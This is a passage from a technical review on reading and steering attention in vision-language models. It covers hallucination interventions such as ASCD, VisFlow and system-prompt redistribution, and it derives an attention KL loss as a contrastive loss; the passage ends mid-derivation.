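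The length of a contribution is still not its effect on the answer, because direction matters too. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. If we ignore later layers and the final normalization, a contribution $c_j = a_{ij} f(x_j)$ changes the model's preference for "red" over "blue" by

$$c_j \cdot (u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{blue}}),$$

where $u$ is the vector the output matrix uses to score a word. If the patch's contribution is at right angles to this difference, it has no direct effect on the choice of color, however long it is. It might describe the shape of the bus instead. A sink's contribution of 0.03 would then matter more if it happened to point towards "red". Later layers can also turn a contribution that has no direct effect into one that does, so to find the total effect we have to change something and rerun the model.

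### Changing the values of weakly attended patches

Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, changed values in the same way, but inside the image encoder, where patches attend to one another before the language model receives them. In the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention is spread out in the early layers, concentrates on a few patches in layers 11 to 17 and then spreads out again. In layers 11 to 17, the quarter of patches with the least attention contributed more to the output than expected from their small weights.

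They replaced the values of those patches with the average over the whole image and had the model describe 500 photographs. The share of descriptions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture fell from 45.0% to 30.8%. The F1 score for naming the objects that were there hardly changed (74.2 before, 74.1 after). Setting the values to zero or taking them from another picture gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on which replacement is used.

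They then kept the wording of the original descriptions fixed and recomputed the probability of each object's name. With averaged values, the mean log-probability fell by 0.156 for hallucinated objects, which corresponds to a 14% lower probability, and by 0.020, or 2%, for objects in the picture. So the change mostly lowered the probability of hallucinated objects, rather than of objects in general.

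The controls applied the same replacement in the same layers to a different quarter of the patches.

| Patches with averaged values | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Share of all mentioned objects that were hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 13.3% |
| Least attended quarter | 30.8% | 9.6% |
| Random quarter | 39.6% | 12.6% |
| Most attended quarter | 42.4% | 18.1% |

The choice of patches clearly matters, but averaging a random quarter of the patches gave more than a third of the reduction in the first column, so part of the benefit seems to come from blurring the encoder's values in general. In the early and late layers, choosing the least attended patches worked no better than choosing random ones. Kim and colleagues also did the reverse and amplified what the least attended patches added in the middle layers. Doubling it caused significantly more hallucination than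 equally large changes to the most attended patches or to random ones. At five times the normal strength, the descriptions got so bad overall that little can be concluded about hallucination specifically.

The benefit was much smaller in newer models. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 31.4% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.6% to 27.8% in InternVL2.5, where the drop amounts to 4 descriptions out of 500. The LLaVA results are good evidence that patches with low attention can still contribute to hallucination, but not that such patches are a main cause of it in current models.

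The intervention also raised the language model's average attention to the image from 8.9% to 14.7%, although Kim and colleagues had not changed any of the language model's parameters. A rise in image attention can therefore be a side effect of better image tokens rather than the reason the answers improve.

### A token's position is not its content

An attention map assigns each weight to a place in the image. We can read the map as a list of evidence only if each patch's token describes only that patch. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that tokens do not always meet this condition.

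A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a vector, was trained on pictures of three objects in a row or column. It had to tell from an image token, as the token entered the language model, whether it belonged to the first, second or third object. After training on object tokens from 90 pictures, the probe was almost perfect on new ones. Applied to the background, it produced strips that lined up with the objects, so empty background near the third object was encoded as "third".

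The model uses information about where objects are in the picture. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues replaced the state of the last prompt position with the state from a run on a different picture and question. Up to layer 19, this had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, the model looked to the place the other question asked about and answered with the color of the square there in the original picture. From layer 23, it answered with the color from the other picture. So the last position first holds the place of the object in question and only later its color. On photographs, strengthening the encoder's layout information in all image tokens, including the background, corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers about spatial relations. This figure doesn't count right answers that the change may have made wrong.

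If the question is what stands to the left of our bus, attention to the sky might therefore pick up useful evidence about the layout. It might also fall on a sink, which contains almost nothing about the picture, and an attention map would look the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to decode the tokens into words. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) does this in every layer to see which words for objects and attributes rank highest inside and outside the object's bounding box.

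The information a patch carries can also depend on the text. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that language about a goal, such as what to count, changes the states of the image tokens on the relevant objects, and that these changes affect the answer. The causal mask allows this only if the text comes before the image. In that case, two attention maps with identical weights on the same patches can reflect different information.

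### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested four open models on TextVQA, which has questions about writing in photographs. For each patch *j*, they divided the attention under the actual question by the attention under a general request to describe the image. They then compared the region containing the answer, *B*, with all other regions of the same size:

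$$r_j = \frac{a_j(\text{question})}{a_j(\text{description})}, \qquad \text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{j \in B} r_j}{\text{mean over same-sized regions } B' \text{ of } \sum_{j \in B'} r_j} .$$

The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A model could get a ratio above 1 fairly easily by attending to all the writing in the picture, without finding the right words, because most regions of a photograph contain no writing. But Liu and colleagues got a similar result with the regions that people marked as the evidence.

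The models may fail because their image tokens contain too little detail. Zhang and colleagues gave them an enlarged crop of the right region in addition to the whole picture. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 70.0% where the answer took up less than 0.5% of the image, but only from 50.7% to 57.0% where it took up 5% or more. For LLaVA-1.5, 0.5% of the image is about three patches. The model may attend to exactly the right three and still be unable to read a shop sign, and more attention to those tokens would not add the missing detail.

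### Evidence that is present but not used

In other cases the image tokens do contain what the model needs. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models on edited pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models almost always answered incorrectly, typically giving the normal number. The researchers then trained a separate network to redraw a picture from the image tokens in the model's last layer. They used only ordinary photographs for this training, so it would not have taught the network to add extra legs. In 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures, people counted the abnormal number of legs.

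Answer tokens cannot attend to the image tokens' last-layer states, because no attention layer follows. But the model computes those states from the image tokens in earlier layers, so those layers must also have contained the information, though perhaps in a form that the language model could not easily use. The redrawing network has six layers of its own and an image generator, so it can extract much more than a single attention head.

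Li and colleagues also tested whether models can choose between the image and prior knowledge when told to. Each of their 3,049 examples has a picture that contradicts common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The model answers the same question twice, once from the image alone and once ignoring the image. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right candidate a higher probability than the wrong one. A parallel test replaces the picture with a sentence that states the same false fact. We can work out how often the model changed its answer as instructed from the averages over six models.

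| What the model preferred | Evidence in a picture | Evidence in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer under both instructions | 14.7% | 43.4% |
| The common-knowledge answer both times | 54.3% | 26.1% |
| The answer from the evidence both times | 31.1% | 30.5% |

With pictures, the instruction made no difference in about 85% of cases. The models were about equally bad at ignoring a picture and ignoring a sentence, so the whole gap between the columns comes from cases where they failed to follow the picture. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because the sentence states the answer outright, while the picture has to be interpreted, such as a balance scale for "which is heavier?"

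Fine-tuning on one type of question, mostly about places and times, raised the share of fully correct examples from 14.7% to 52.7%. Without fine-tuning or instruction, setting a single learned direction in the model's internal state raised it to 37.7%, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. So these models can often use what is in the picture, but don't do so reliably. The evidence for this is weaker for counts, where fine-tuning helped less. The main redrawing test was about counts, so the models may have trouble counting the legs in the picture, as well as trouble preferring that count to what they already know.

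Models sometimes follow the image in such conflicts. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models reported an object's unusual color in 64 to 79% of clear images. As the researchers made the color harder to see, the influence of the usual color grew in five of six models, from 6–12% to 10–36% on the paper's scale. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes models that correctly answer preliminary questions about the visual evidence but then complete a sentence wrongly because its wording makes another ending very likely. Rewording the sentence without changing its visual content could change the result.

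*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates the strength of the evidence from the weight the model gives to its source. Suppose a blurred picture favors "blue" with a strength of 1 and a clear caption favors "red" with a strength of 3. If the model multiplies visual evidence by 1.5 and text by 0.8, "red" still wins, 2.4 to 1.5. The model follows the text although it gives more weight to vision. These weights are not attention weights, but the example shows why we can't infer from the answer which source the model favors.

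A model may also answer correctly while relying little on the image. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) reports two types of question on which a model was 89–90% accurate, although none of three interventions on its visual processing had a significant effect. A knockout without effect is weak evidence on its own, as the last section explained, but the model also kept much of its accuracy on these questions when the researchers corrupted the images.

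### From an attention map to a claim about evidence

*Evidence-RL* (2026) notes that blurring or removing the whole picture can show that the answer depends on the image, but not that it depends on the part that makes the answer true. A model might answer "red" for our bus because the street looks like London. It would pass the blurring test, but it would still answer "red" if we painted the bus green.

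*Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for valid evidence. The evidence should make the right answer more likely, breaking its link to that answer should remove the benefit, and linking it to a different answer should make that answer more likely instead. The paper finds that accuracy doesn't always track this dependence, so a model that does better with extra visual evidence may not be using it to support the right answer.

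The table lists claims that one might make from an attention map of the bus photograph, and what else one would need to test.

| Claim | Why the map is not enough | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The question directed attention to the bus. | Some patches get attention whatever the user asks. | Compare with the map for a general request to describe the image. |
| The bus patches contributed most to this head's output. | The weights leave out the value vectors. | Multiply each weight by its transformed value, and compare lengths and directions. |
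| The attended patches contain the color. | A token can hold information about other parts of the image, or almost none. | Decode the tokens, or patch in states from a recolored bus and see whether the answer follows. |
| The answer needed direct access to the image at this step. | The text may already contain the information. | Block that connection alone, then block the indirect routes as well. |
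| The model said "red" because the bus is red. | The language prior or the rest of the scene could give the same answer. | Recolor only the bus. Separately, recolor something irrelevant. |
| The model ignored the image. | Image information can reach the answer through text tokens. | Swap the picture for one with a different answer, keeping the question the same. |
| Weakly attended patches had no influence. | Small weights can go with large values. | Replace their values, with random and strongly attended patches as controls. |
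| The model saw the evidence but reasoned badly. | The right patches may lack the necessary detail. | Add an enlarged crop, and ask about the detail on its own. |
| Prior knowledge overrode the image. | The visual evidence may have been weak or hard to read. | Vary the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior separately. |

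## Can attention be steered while the model runs?

Anyone who can read a model's attention weights while it runs can also change them, without changing its parameters. If a model calls a green bus red because it barely attended to the image, raising the weights on the image might correct the answer. Researchers have built many methods on this idea, mostly to reduce hallucination. The methods differ in when they intervene, which heads they change, and which tokens lose attention as a result.

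### What a boost does to the budget

The basic operation adds a constant *c* to the score of every token in a group, such as all image tokens, before the softmax. This multiplies the exponential of each score by $b = e^c$, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If the group had an attention mass of *m*, its new mass is

$$m' = \frac{bm}{1 - m + bm} .$$

Gupta and colleagues instead multiply the weights by *b* after the softmax and then rescale them, which gives the same result. The table shows the effect of *b* = 10, which adds 2.3 to each score.

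| Image mass before | Image mass after | Change in each image token's weight | Change in every other token's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | × 9.2 | × 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | × 6.9 | × 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | × 1.8 | × 0.18 |

The extra mass comes from all the other tokens, in proportion to their original weights. Suppose a head assigns 0.05 to the image, 0.80 to the system prompt and 0.15 to the question. After the boost, the weights are 0.34, 0.55 and 0.10. Most of the extra mass comes from the system prompt, and if that mass was on an attention sink, little information is lost. But the question also loses 31% of its weight, and its tokens may encode the color of the bus. The head's output can also grow, because weight has moved from a sink with short value vectors to patches with longer ones.

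Every image token gains by the same factor, so an irrelevant patch of sky gains proportionally as much as the bus. *Attention to details, logits to truth* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2026) objects to uniform boosting for this reason and mainly boosts the image tokens most similar to the text.

### The right source at the right word

Gupta and colleagues tested boosting on their task with contradictory images and captions. In all layers and heads, they boosted attention to the image when the model began to write the spatial relation shown in the image, and attention to the caption when it began to write the relation stated in the caption. For comparison, they also boosted attention to the image throughout the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

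| Model | Boost | Picture's version | Caption's version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 24.3 | 54.1 | 21.3 |
| | Image throughout | 15.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| | Right source at the right word | 52.9 | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 31.3 | 63.9 | 28.5 |
| | Image throughout | 31.8 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| | Right source at the right word | 39.6 | 84.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 55.7 | 81.4 | 50.7 |
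| | Image throughout | 29.0 | 30.7 | 16.1 |
| | Right source at the right word | 59.3 | 87.6 | 53.4 |

Gupta and colleagues report that the boosts increased the mass about 11-fold for LLaVA-OneVision and 13-fold for the Qwen models. If the image starts with a mass of 0.05, an 11-fold rise takes it to 0.55 and requires a *b* of about 23. Joint accuracy varied by less than 1.1 points over a range of boost strengths and declined only when the boost was very strong.

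Boosting attention to the image throughout made the two 7B models worse even at describing the picture, so more image attention is not better in general, at least at this strength. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the constant boost also never raises attention to the caption. Boosting the image only at the picture's relation would separate the effect of timing from the effect of boosting the caption.

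LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved as much on the caption as on the picture, even though it already attended mainly to text, so too little attention to the image can't have been its only problem. The caption half may also have benefited from coming after the picture half, because a model that has just written the correct relation for the picture can rule that relation out for the caption.

The method requires knowing in advance which word depends on which source. Here the prescribed sentence provided that information. For a free description, the method needs a way to detect these dependencies while the model generates the text.

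### Detecting when the image is needed

Bu, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Conscious Gaze*, built such a detector. Before each word, it takes the 40 to 60 likeliest candidates and computes the logit of each, the score that the model later converts into a probability, under four conditions: with image and text, with only one of them, and with neither. For a candidate *y*, the interaction between image and text is

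$$I_y = \ell_y(\text{both}) - \ell_y(\text{image}) - \ell_y(\text{text}) + \ell_y(\text{neither}) .$$

If this value is similar for all candidates, the interaction favors none of them, and the method does nothing. If the values vary by more than a set threshold, the method raises the image scores in the middle layers, only at the current position. Nouns and verbs triggered this change three to four times as often as words like "the" and "of". The extra runs made generation about 1.3 times slower. *See Only When Needed* (2026) also intervenes only when the next word needs the image.

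The detector misses effects of the image that don't depend on the text. If the image raises the logit of "green" by the same amount with or without the text, the interaction for "green" is zero, even if the image decides the answer.

Bu and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks that most of this research uses. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. CHAIR counts the objects in a model's description that are not in the picture. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method raised the F1 score on POPE from 79.5 to 86.2 when the model sampled words at random according to their probabilities. With beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and picks the most likely one, the method raised it only from 85.0 to 86.1. Switching from sampling to beam search, with no change to attention, would therefore achieve most of the larger gain.

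### Contrasting two runs

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each word, once normally and once under conditions that encourage mistakes, and subtracts a scaled copy of the second run's logits from the first's. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image in the second run, while instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) starts the second run's prompt with a misleading line such as "You are a confused object detector".

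Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *ASCD*, measured what these disturbances do to attention in LLaVA-1.5, using 500 photographs. Both moved attention from the image to the text, and stronger disturbances moved more. The shifts marked in their results are small, about 0.012 down for the image and 0.014 up for the text. They concluded that one might as well steer attention directly, and proposed attention-steerable contrastive decoding (ASCD), which computes

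$$\ell_{\text{final}} = (1 + \alpha)\,\ell_{\text{raised}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{lowered}} ,$$

where the two terms are the logits from a run with raised visual attention and a run with lowered visual attention.

In the green bus example with α = 1, suppose the raised run gives "green" a logit of 3 and "red" 2, while the lowered run gives "green" 1 and "red" 3. The final logits are 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 for "green" and 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 for "red", so the lead of "green" over "red" grows from 1 in the raised run to 4. If "green" led by the same margin in both runs, the subtraction would leave that margin unchanged, so the method amplifies only leads that depend on visual attention.

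Contrastive decoding compares two outputs of a trained model without changing its parameters, whereas a contrastive loss is a training objective that raises the scores of chosen items relative to competing ones.

In the run that raises visual attention, ASCD changes only certain heads. For each of 500 reference images, the researchers listed the 32 heads with the highest ratio of text attention to image attention, then kept the heads that appeared most often. These heads were largely the same for photographs and chest X-rays but differed between models. Raising visual attention in 32 of these heads worked better than raising it in 32 random heads or in all heads. The other run lowers attention to the few image tokens that receive the most.

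ASCD changes each attention score by a fraction of its absolute value rather than by a constant. If the fraction is 0.5, scores of 4 and −4 both rise by 2, while a score of 0 doesn't change. An image patch with a strongly negative score can therefore gain as much as one with a strongly positive score.

ASCD reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 53.2% to 35.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.2% to 24.4% in Qwen2.5-VL. It changed accuracy on general questions much less. LLaVA-1.5's score went from 57.8 to 57.9 on TextVQA, stayed at 61.3 on GQA, and rose from 67.6 to 69.5 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The CHAIR results don't include how many of the real objects the descriptions mentioned, so part of the drop in hallucination could come from descriptions that mention fewer objects.

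An earlier version of the paper, *ASCD* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), breaks the POPE results down by type of question. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 89.5% when the absent objects were random, but fell from 83.6% to 82.9% when they were objects that often appear in such scenes. The language prior is most misleading on the second type of question, so we would expect better use of the image to help most there.

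It's also unclear whether the attention shift explains why contrastive decoding works when it does. When the researchers reproduced VCD, it shifted attention as described but raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained hallucinated objects from 53.2% to 56.8%.

ASCD also can't use FlashAttention, because it edits attention weights. Wang and colleagues suggest using a KL divergence loss to train the model to reproduce the steered attention, so that the weights no longer need editing at run time.

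### Too little image, or too much system prompt?

Most of these methods assume that models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image. Bu and colleagues support this with 2,000 descriptions by InstructBLIP, in which 67% of hallucinations came after attention to the image had dropped below 20%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the correctly named objects also came after the drop. Descriptions often start with obvious objects and end with doubtful ones, so later words could be less accurate and attend less to the image without one causing the other.

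Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, instead blame the system prompt, whose attention sinks, they argue, take up weight that should go to the image and the question. They tested this on the yes-bias, the tendency of models to answer "yes" whatever the question. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, they removed all attention from the system prompt and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. This is the formula above applied to the system prompt with *b* = 0. If the system prompt held 0.70 of the attention mass, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

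| Benchmark | Correct share of "yes" | Model's share of "yes", before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34% | 45% → 33% | 83.7% → 88.4% |
| HallusionBench | 42% | 90% → 60% | 45.6% → 53.3% |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 86% → 67% | 60.2% → 66.0% |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92% → 86% | 57.5% → 62.8% |
| Winoground | 50% | 95% → 75% | 53.4% → 57.9% |
| MME | 50% | 42% → 29% | 79.0% → 72.8% |

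Two methods that increase attention to the image had much less effect, leaving accuracy on HallusionBench at 45.6% and 46.0%. But they also changed attention less, and one only doubled the image weights in selected heads, so the difference in results partly reflects how strong each intervention was.

A better comparison moves the same amount of attention from the system prompt to either the image or the question. Moving it to the question worked better on HallusionBench (58.0%, compared with 51.5% for the image), NaturalBench (67.5% compared with 65.6%), SugarCrepe and Winoground, and made no difference on BEAF. This is good evidence against the view that only the image lacks attention. However, the 58.0% on HallusionBench is only slightly above the 57.8% that a model would score by answering "no" to every question.

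The model may have used the picture better, or it may just have said "no" more often. Accuracy rose on the five benchmarks where the model had said "yes" too often, and fell on MME, where it had already said "yes" too rarely. Chan and colleagues instead attribute this pattern to the kind of task. They think late attention to the system prompt makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the scene, which is enough for MME's questions about landmarks and film posters but not for finer distinctions. The POPE results fit both explanations. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on questions about objects that would suit the scene, where the model had said "yes" too often, and fell from 90.4% to 88.7% on questions about random objects.

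Other results in the paper favor the simpler explanation. On NaturalBench questions with answers A and B instead of yes and no, the share of question pairs the model got completely right rose by only 1% in relative terms, compared with 61% on the yes-or-no questions. Finer use of the image should have helped with both. In another test, the model had to say whether a scene with strawberries on a pizza was normal. The intervention changed its answer from "yes" to "no", but its explanation called the combination unusual both before and after. On Winoground, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 7.4% to 19.5%, still below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each question.

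Setting the attention weights on the system prompt to zero without redistributing them to other tokens had almost no effect, as we would expect if those weights sat mostly on sinks with short value vectors. The benefit came from the larger contributions of the image and question tokens rather than from ignoring the system prompt.

The intervention works only in a narrow range of conditions. It did harm when applied in the first half of the layers, and moving more than 30% of a group's attention in all layers at once tended to make the model stop working. LLaVA-1.5-13B didn't improve consistently, and Qwen2-VL-7B gained at most 0.5%. The researchers suggest that Qwen's training may already have led it to distribute attention more efficiently.

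### Choosing heads and tokens

*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang et al., 2025) introduces VisFlow, which combines several of these ideas. VisFlow boosts attention to the image tokens that other image tokens attend to most. It also weakens attention to the system prompt in heads that attend mainly to the system prompt, and attention to text in early-layer heads that attend mainly to text. In LLaVA-1.5, it cuts system-prompt weights in the chosen heads by 60%, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. A head that gave the system prompt 0.90 of its attention and everything else 0.10 would then give them 0.78 and 0.22.

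Tang and colleagues switched off the top four heads of each kind to see which ones matter for describing pictures. They also removed one part of VisFlow at a time.

| LLaVA-1.5 | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 59.1% |
| Four image heads off | 46% | 56.4% |
| Four system-prompt heads off | 20% | 58.0% |
| Four early text heads off | 15% | 57.4% |
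| Four random heads off | 20% | 56.0% |
| Full VisFlow | 15% | 63.1% |
| VisFlow without the token boost | 16% | 56.7% |
| VisFlow without weakening text heads | 18% | 61.1% |
| VisFlow without weakening system-prompt heads | 12% | 60.1% |

The accuracy of a description depends largely on a few heads. The model needs these heads, but that doesn't show that they attend to the image too little. The system-prompt heads seem to matter little for descriptions. The model hallucinated least when VisFlow left them unchanged, though it then mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the image. Chan and colleagues' result for yes-or-no answers therefore doesn't seem to carry over to descriptions, although they intervened only in late layers, while VisFlow weakens these heads at every depth.

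VisFlow's settings depend on the benchmark. It multiplies the weights of image sinks by 0.4 for descriptions but by 20 for POPE, the same factor it uses there for other prominent image tokens. Tang and colleagues compared boost strengths on POPE itself, where 20 gave the best result. They think the sinks summarize the whole scene, whereas Kang and colleagues had found that blocking the sinks hardly mattered. A user with a new kind of question wouldn't know which settings to use.

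Ranking these methods by their reported gains is risky. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. VisFlow's POPE scores are averages over the benchmark's three types of question. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token.

| Method | Decoding | POPE F1, before and after | Descriptions with a hallucinated object, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCD | Greedy | 84.1 → 86.3 | 53.2% → 35.6% |
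| VisFlow | Greedy | 77.2 → 87.0 | 20.0% → 15.0% |
| Conscious Gaze | Sampling | 79.5 → 86.2 | 24.5% → 19.6% |
| Conscious Gaze | Beam search | 85.0 → 86.1 | 19.5% → 17.6% |

The POPE scores all lie within a point of each other after steering, but before steering they range over almost eight points for the same model. VisFlow's gain of nearly ten points therefore reflects its low starting score more than the method. The last column depends heavily on the length of the descriptions. VisFlow and the Conscious Gaze runs shown here stopped after 64 tokens. When Bu and colleagues allowed 512, the share with sampling was 54.2% before steering and 51.5% after.

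### Is the answer position too late?

A one-word answer is generated from the last position of the prompt, so a method that starts with the second generated token has no effect on it. Boosting attention to the image at that last position still can't change what the question tokens have already encoded. If the answer depends on those tokens, as short answers about spatial relations often do, the boost takes attention away from them and may make the answer worse.

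Indirect evidence suggests that boosting attention only at the answer position has some effect on yes-or-no questions, though usually a small one. Conscious Gaze changes only the newest position, and with beam search it raised POPE scores by 0.9 to 3.1 points across four models. Gupta and colleagues' boost acted only as the model wrote the relation, and it more than doubled LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy in giving the relation shown in the picture. This shows that a late boost can work, but the relation word came in the middle of a sentence.

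Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, intervene earlier. They run the model for one step and record how much attention each image token receives from the text in each layer. Tokens on relevant objects tend to receive this attention in a few layers, while irrelevant tokens receive it irregularly across the layers. They then start again and block all text tokens, including the question, from attending to the irrelevant image tokens. The image tokens can still attend to one another.

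| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before and after | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| V* (small details) | 42.4 → 50.3 | 78.5 → 84.8 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 55.6 → 60.5 | 68.5 → 74.5 |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 47.8 → 49.9 | 84.9 → 86.0 |
| CountBench (counting) | 47.0 → 50.1 | 87.1 → 89.5 |
| POPE | 85.4 → 88.7 | 87.8 → 89.5 |

Blocking the same number of random tokens in LLaVA-1.5 gave 40.3 on V* and 55.7 on RealWorldQA, so the choice of tokens matters. Unlike most of the methods above, blocking chosen tokens clearly helped a newer model, and it did so on more than hallucination tests.

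Blocking irrelevant patches also tends to reduce the image's share of attention. Suppose a question token gives the image 0.20 of its attention, with 0.15 on irrelevant patches and 0.05 on the bus. Blocking the irrelevant patches spreads their 0.15 over everything else in proportion, which raises the bus's share to 0.05/0.85, or 0.059, but lowers the whole image's share from 0.20 to 0.059. The scores in later layers will also change, so the final shares may differ. Still, the gains fit better with the idea that irrelevant patches were adding misleading information to the text tokens than with the idea that the model had attended too little to the image.

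The block covers the question and answer positions together, so these results don't show which of them made the difference. For one-word answers, applying the same block to the question tokens alone, and separately to the last prompt position alone, would show which one did.

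## How does a loss on attention work, and why is it contrastive?

An attention loss can build a change in attention into the model, whereas run-time steering has to be applied for every answer. The loss is a number computed from attention weights, and an optimizer reduces it just as it reduces the next-token loss. The optimizer can adjust the model's parameters so that answer tokens attend to the relevant part of a picture. With the same mathematics, it can instead adjust the input, as Zhao and colleagues do when they alter images and text to protect them.

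### From a divergence to a contrastive loss

Zhao and colleagues start from the head-averaged distribution described in the section on measurement. For a set of source positions *S*, such as the answer tokens, it gives the average attention $\bar{a}_j^{(l)}$ that each token *j* receives in layer *l*. They then choose a set of target tokens *R* and define a distribution $U_R$ that gives each token in *R* the same weight, $1/|R|$, and all other tokens zero. Their attention-mass loss is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over a set of layers $\mathcal{K}$:

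$$\ell_{\text{mass}}(S,R) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{K}} D_{KL}\left(U_R \parallel \bar{a}^{(l)}\right) .$$

For a single layer we can drop the bar and the index. Tokens outside *R* have zero weight in $U_R$, so only the targets contribute to the sum:

$$D_{KL}(U_R \parallel a) = \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|R|} \log \frac{1/|R|}{a_r} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \log a_r - \log |R| .$$

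Now let $z_j = \log a_j$ for every token with a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, so $a_r$ equals $e^{z_r}$ divided by the sum of all the $e^{z_b}$, which is a softmax. Substituting this gives

$$D_{KL}(U_R \parallel a) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} -\log \frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}} \; - \; \log |R| .$$

The first term is a contrastive loss with several positives. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to items that belong together. It compares one item, the anchor, with its positives, which belong with it, and its negatives, which don't. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) used this form to classify photographs, with all pictures of the same class as positives. In the attention version, the source position is the anchor, the tokens in *R* are the positives, and every other token that the source can attend to is a negative.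 The term $\log|R|$ is constant, so it doesn't affect training.

If *R* is the set of patches on our red bus, the negatives include the sky patches, the system prompt, the question and the earlier answer tokens. The loss therefore pushes attention away from attention sinks and from the question token "bus", even though that token may already carry the color. LLaVA-1.5 stopped working properly when Chen and colleagues removed half of its system prompt, so driving this loss to zero would probably harm the model.

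The loss also depends on the size of *R*. If attention is spread evenly over *n* tokens, the loss is $\log(n/|R|)$. With 600 tokens, that is 4.6 for six targets and 2.3 for sixty, so a lower loss for a larger region doesn't mean the model attends to it more selectively. The loss is infinite if *R* contains a token that none of the sources can attend to. This would happen if the sources were question tokens in a prompt that puts the question before the image.

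### Whose logits?

Zhao and colleagues call the $z_j$ "effective logits". With one head and one source position, they are that head's scaled scores, up to a constant. With averaged heads, they are the logs of the averaged attention, which no head computes, so the name can mislead.

Suppose there are two tokens and two heads. The first head gives the target 0.98 of its attention and the other token 0.02, so its scores for the two differ by 3.89. The second head gives each token 0.5, so its scores are equal. Averaging the two heads' attention gives 0.74 for the target and 0.26 for the other token, so the effective logits differ by 1.05. The average of the two heads' score differences is larger, at 1.95.

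The identity shows that the loss compares targets with competitors and cannot raise one without lowering the other. We can learn little from the identity alone about how attention heads behave, because we can write any distribution with positive entries as a softmax of its own logs. We need the gradient to see which heads change.

### Mass and evenness

The loss combines two quantities that are easier to understand separately. Let *m* be the attention mass on *R*, and let $p_r = a_r/m$ be the share of that mass on each target. Then

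$$D_{KL}(U_R \parallel a) = -\log m + D_{KL}(U_R \parallel p) .$$

The first term depends only on the total attention the targets receive. The second term is zero when they share it equally and grows when some of them get very little.

In an example with four tokens, the first two are the targets, *R*. Attention of (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) puts a mass of 0.2 on *R*, split evenly between the two targets, and the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Attention of (0.19, 0.01, 0.3, 0.5) puts the same mass on *R*, but 95% of it is on the first target. This uneven split raises the loss by 0.83, to 2.44 nats.

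The loss can rise even when the targets receive more attention. At (0.499, 0.001, 0.3, 0.2), the targets receive half of all attention, two and a half times as much as before, but the loss is 3.11 because the second target gets almost none. Whether it makes sense to penalize such uneven attention depends on the task. To count three buses, a model presumably needs to attend to all three. To name the color of one bus, it may need only a few clean patches, and spreading attention evenly over the windows and wheels has no obvious benefit.

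Because the second term of the split is never negative, a loss of $\eta$ guarantees that the mass on *R*, averaged over the layers, is at least $e^{-\eta}$. In a proof about their method, Zhao and colleagues use a weaker bound, $1 - \sqrt{\eta/2}$. At a loss of 0.5, the two bounds are 0.61 and 0.50, and at a loss of 2 they are 0.14 and zero.

### The gradient for one head

Let $s_j$ be the score that a single head gives to token *j* before the softmax, and let $u_j$ be the target weight, which is $1/|R|$ for targets and zero for the rest. Since $\log a_j = s_j - \log \sum_b e^{s_b}$, differentiating the loss gives

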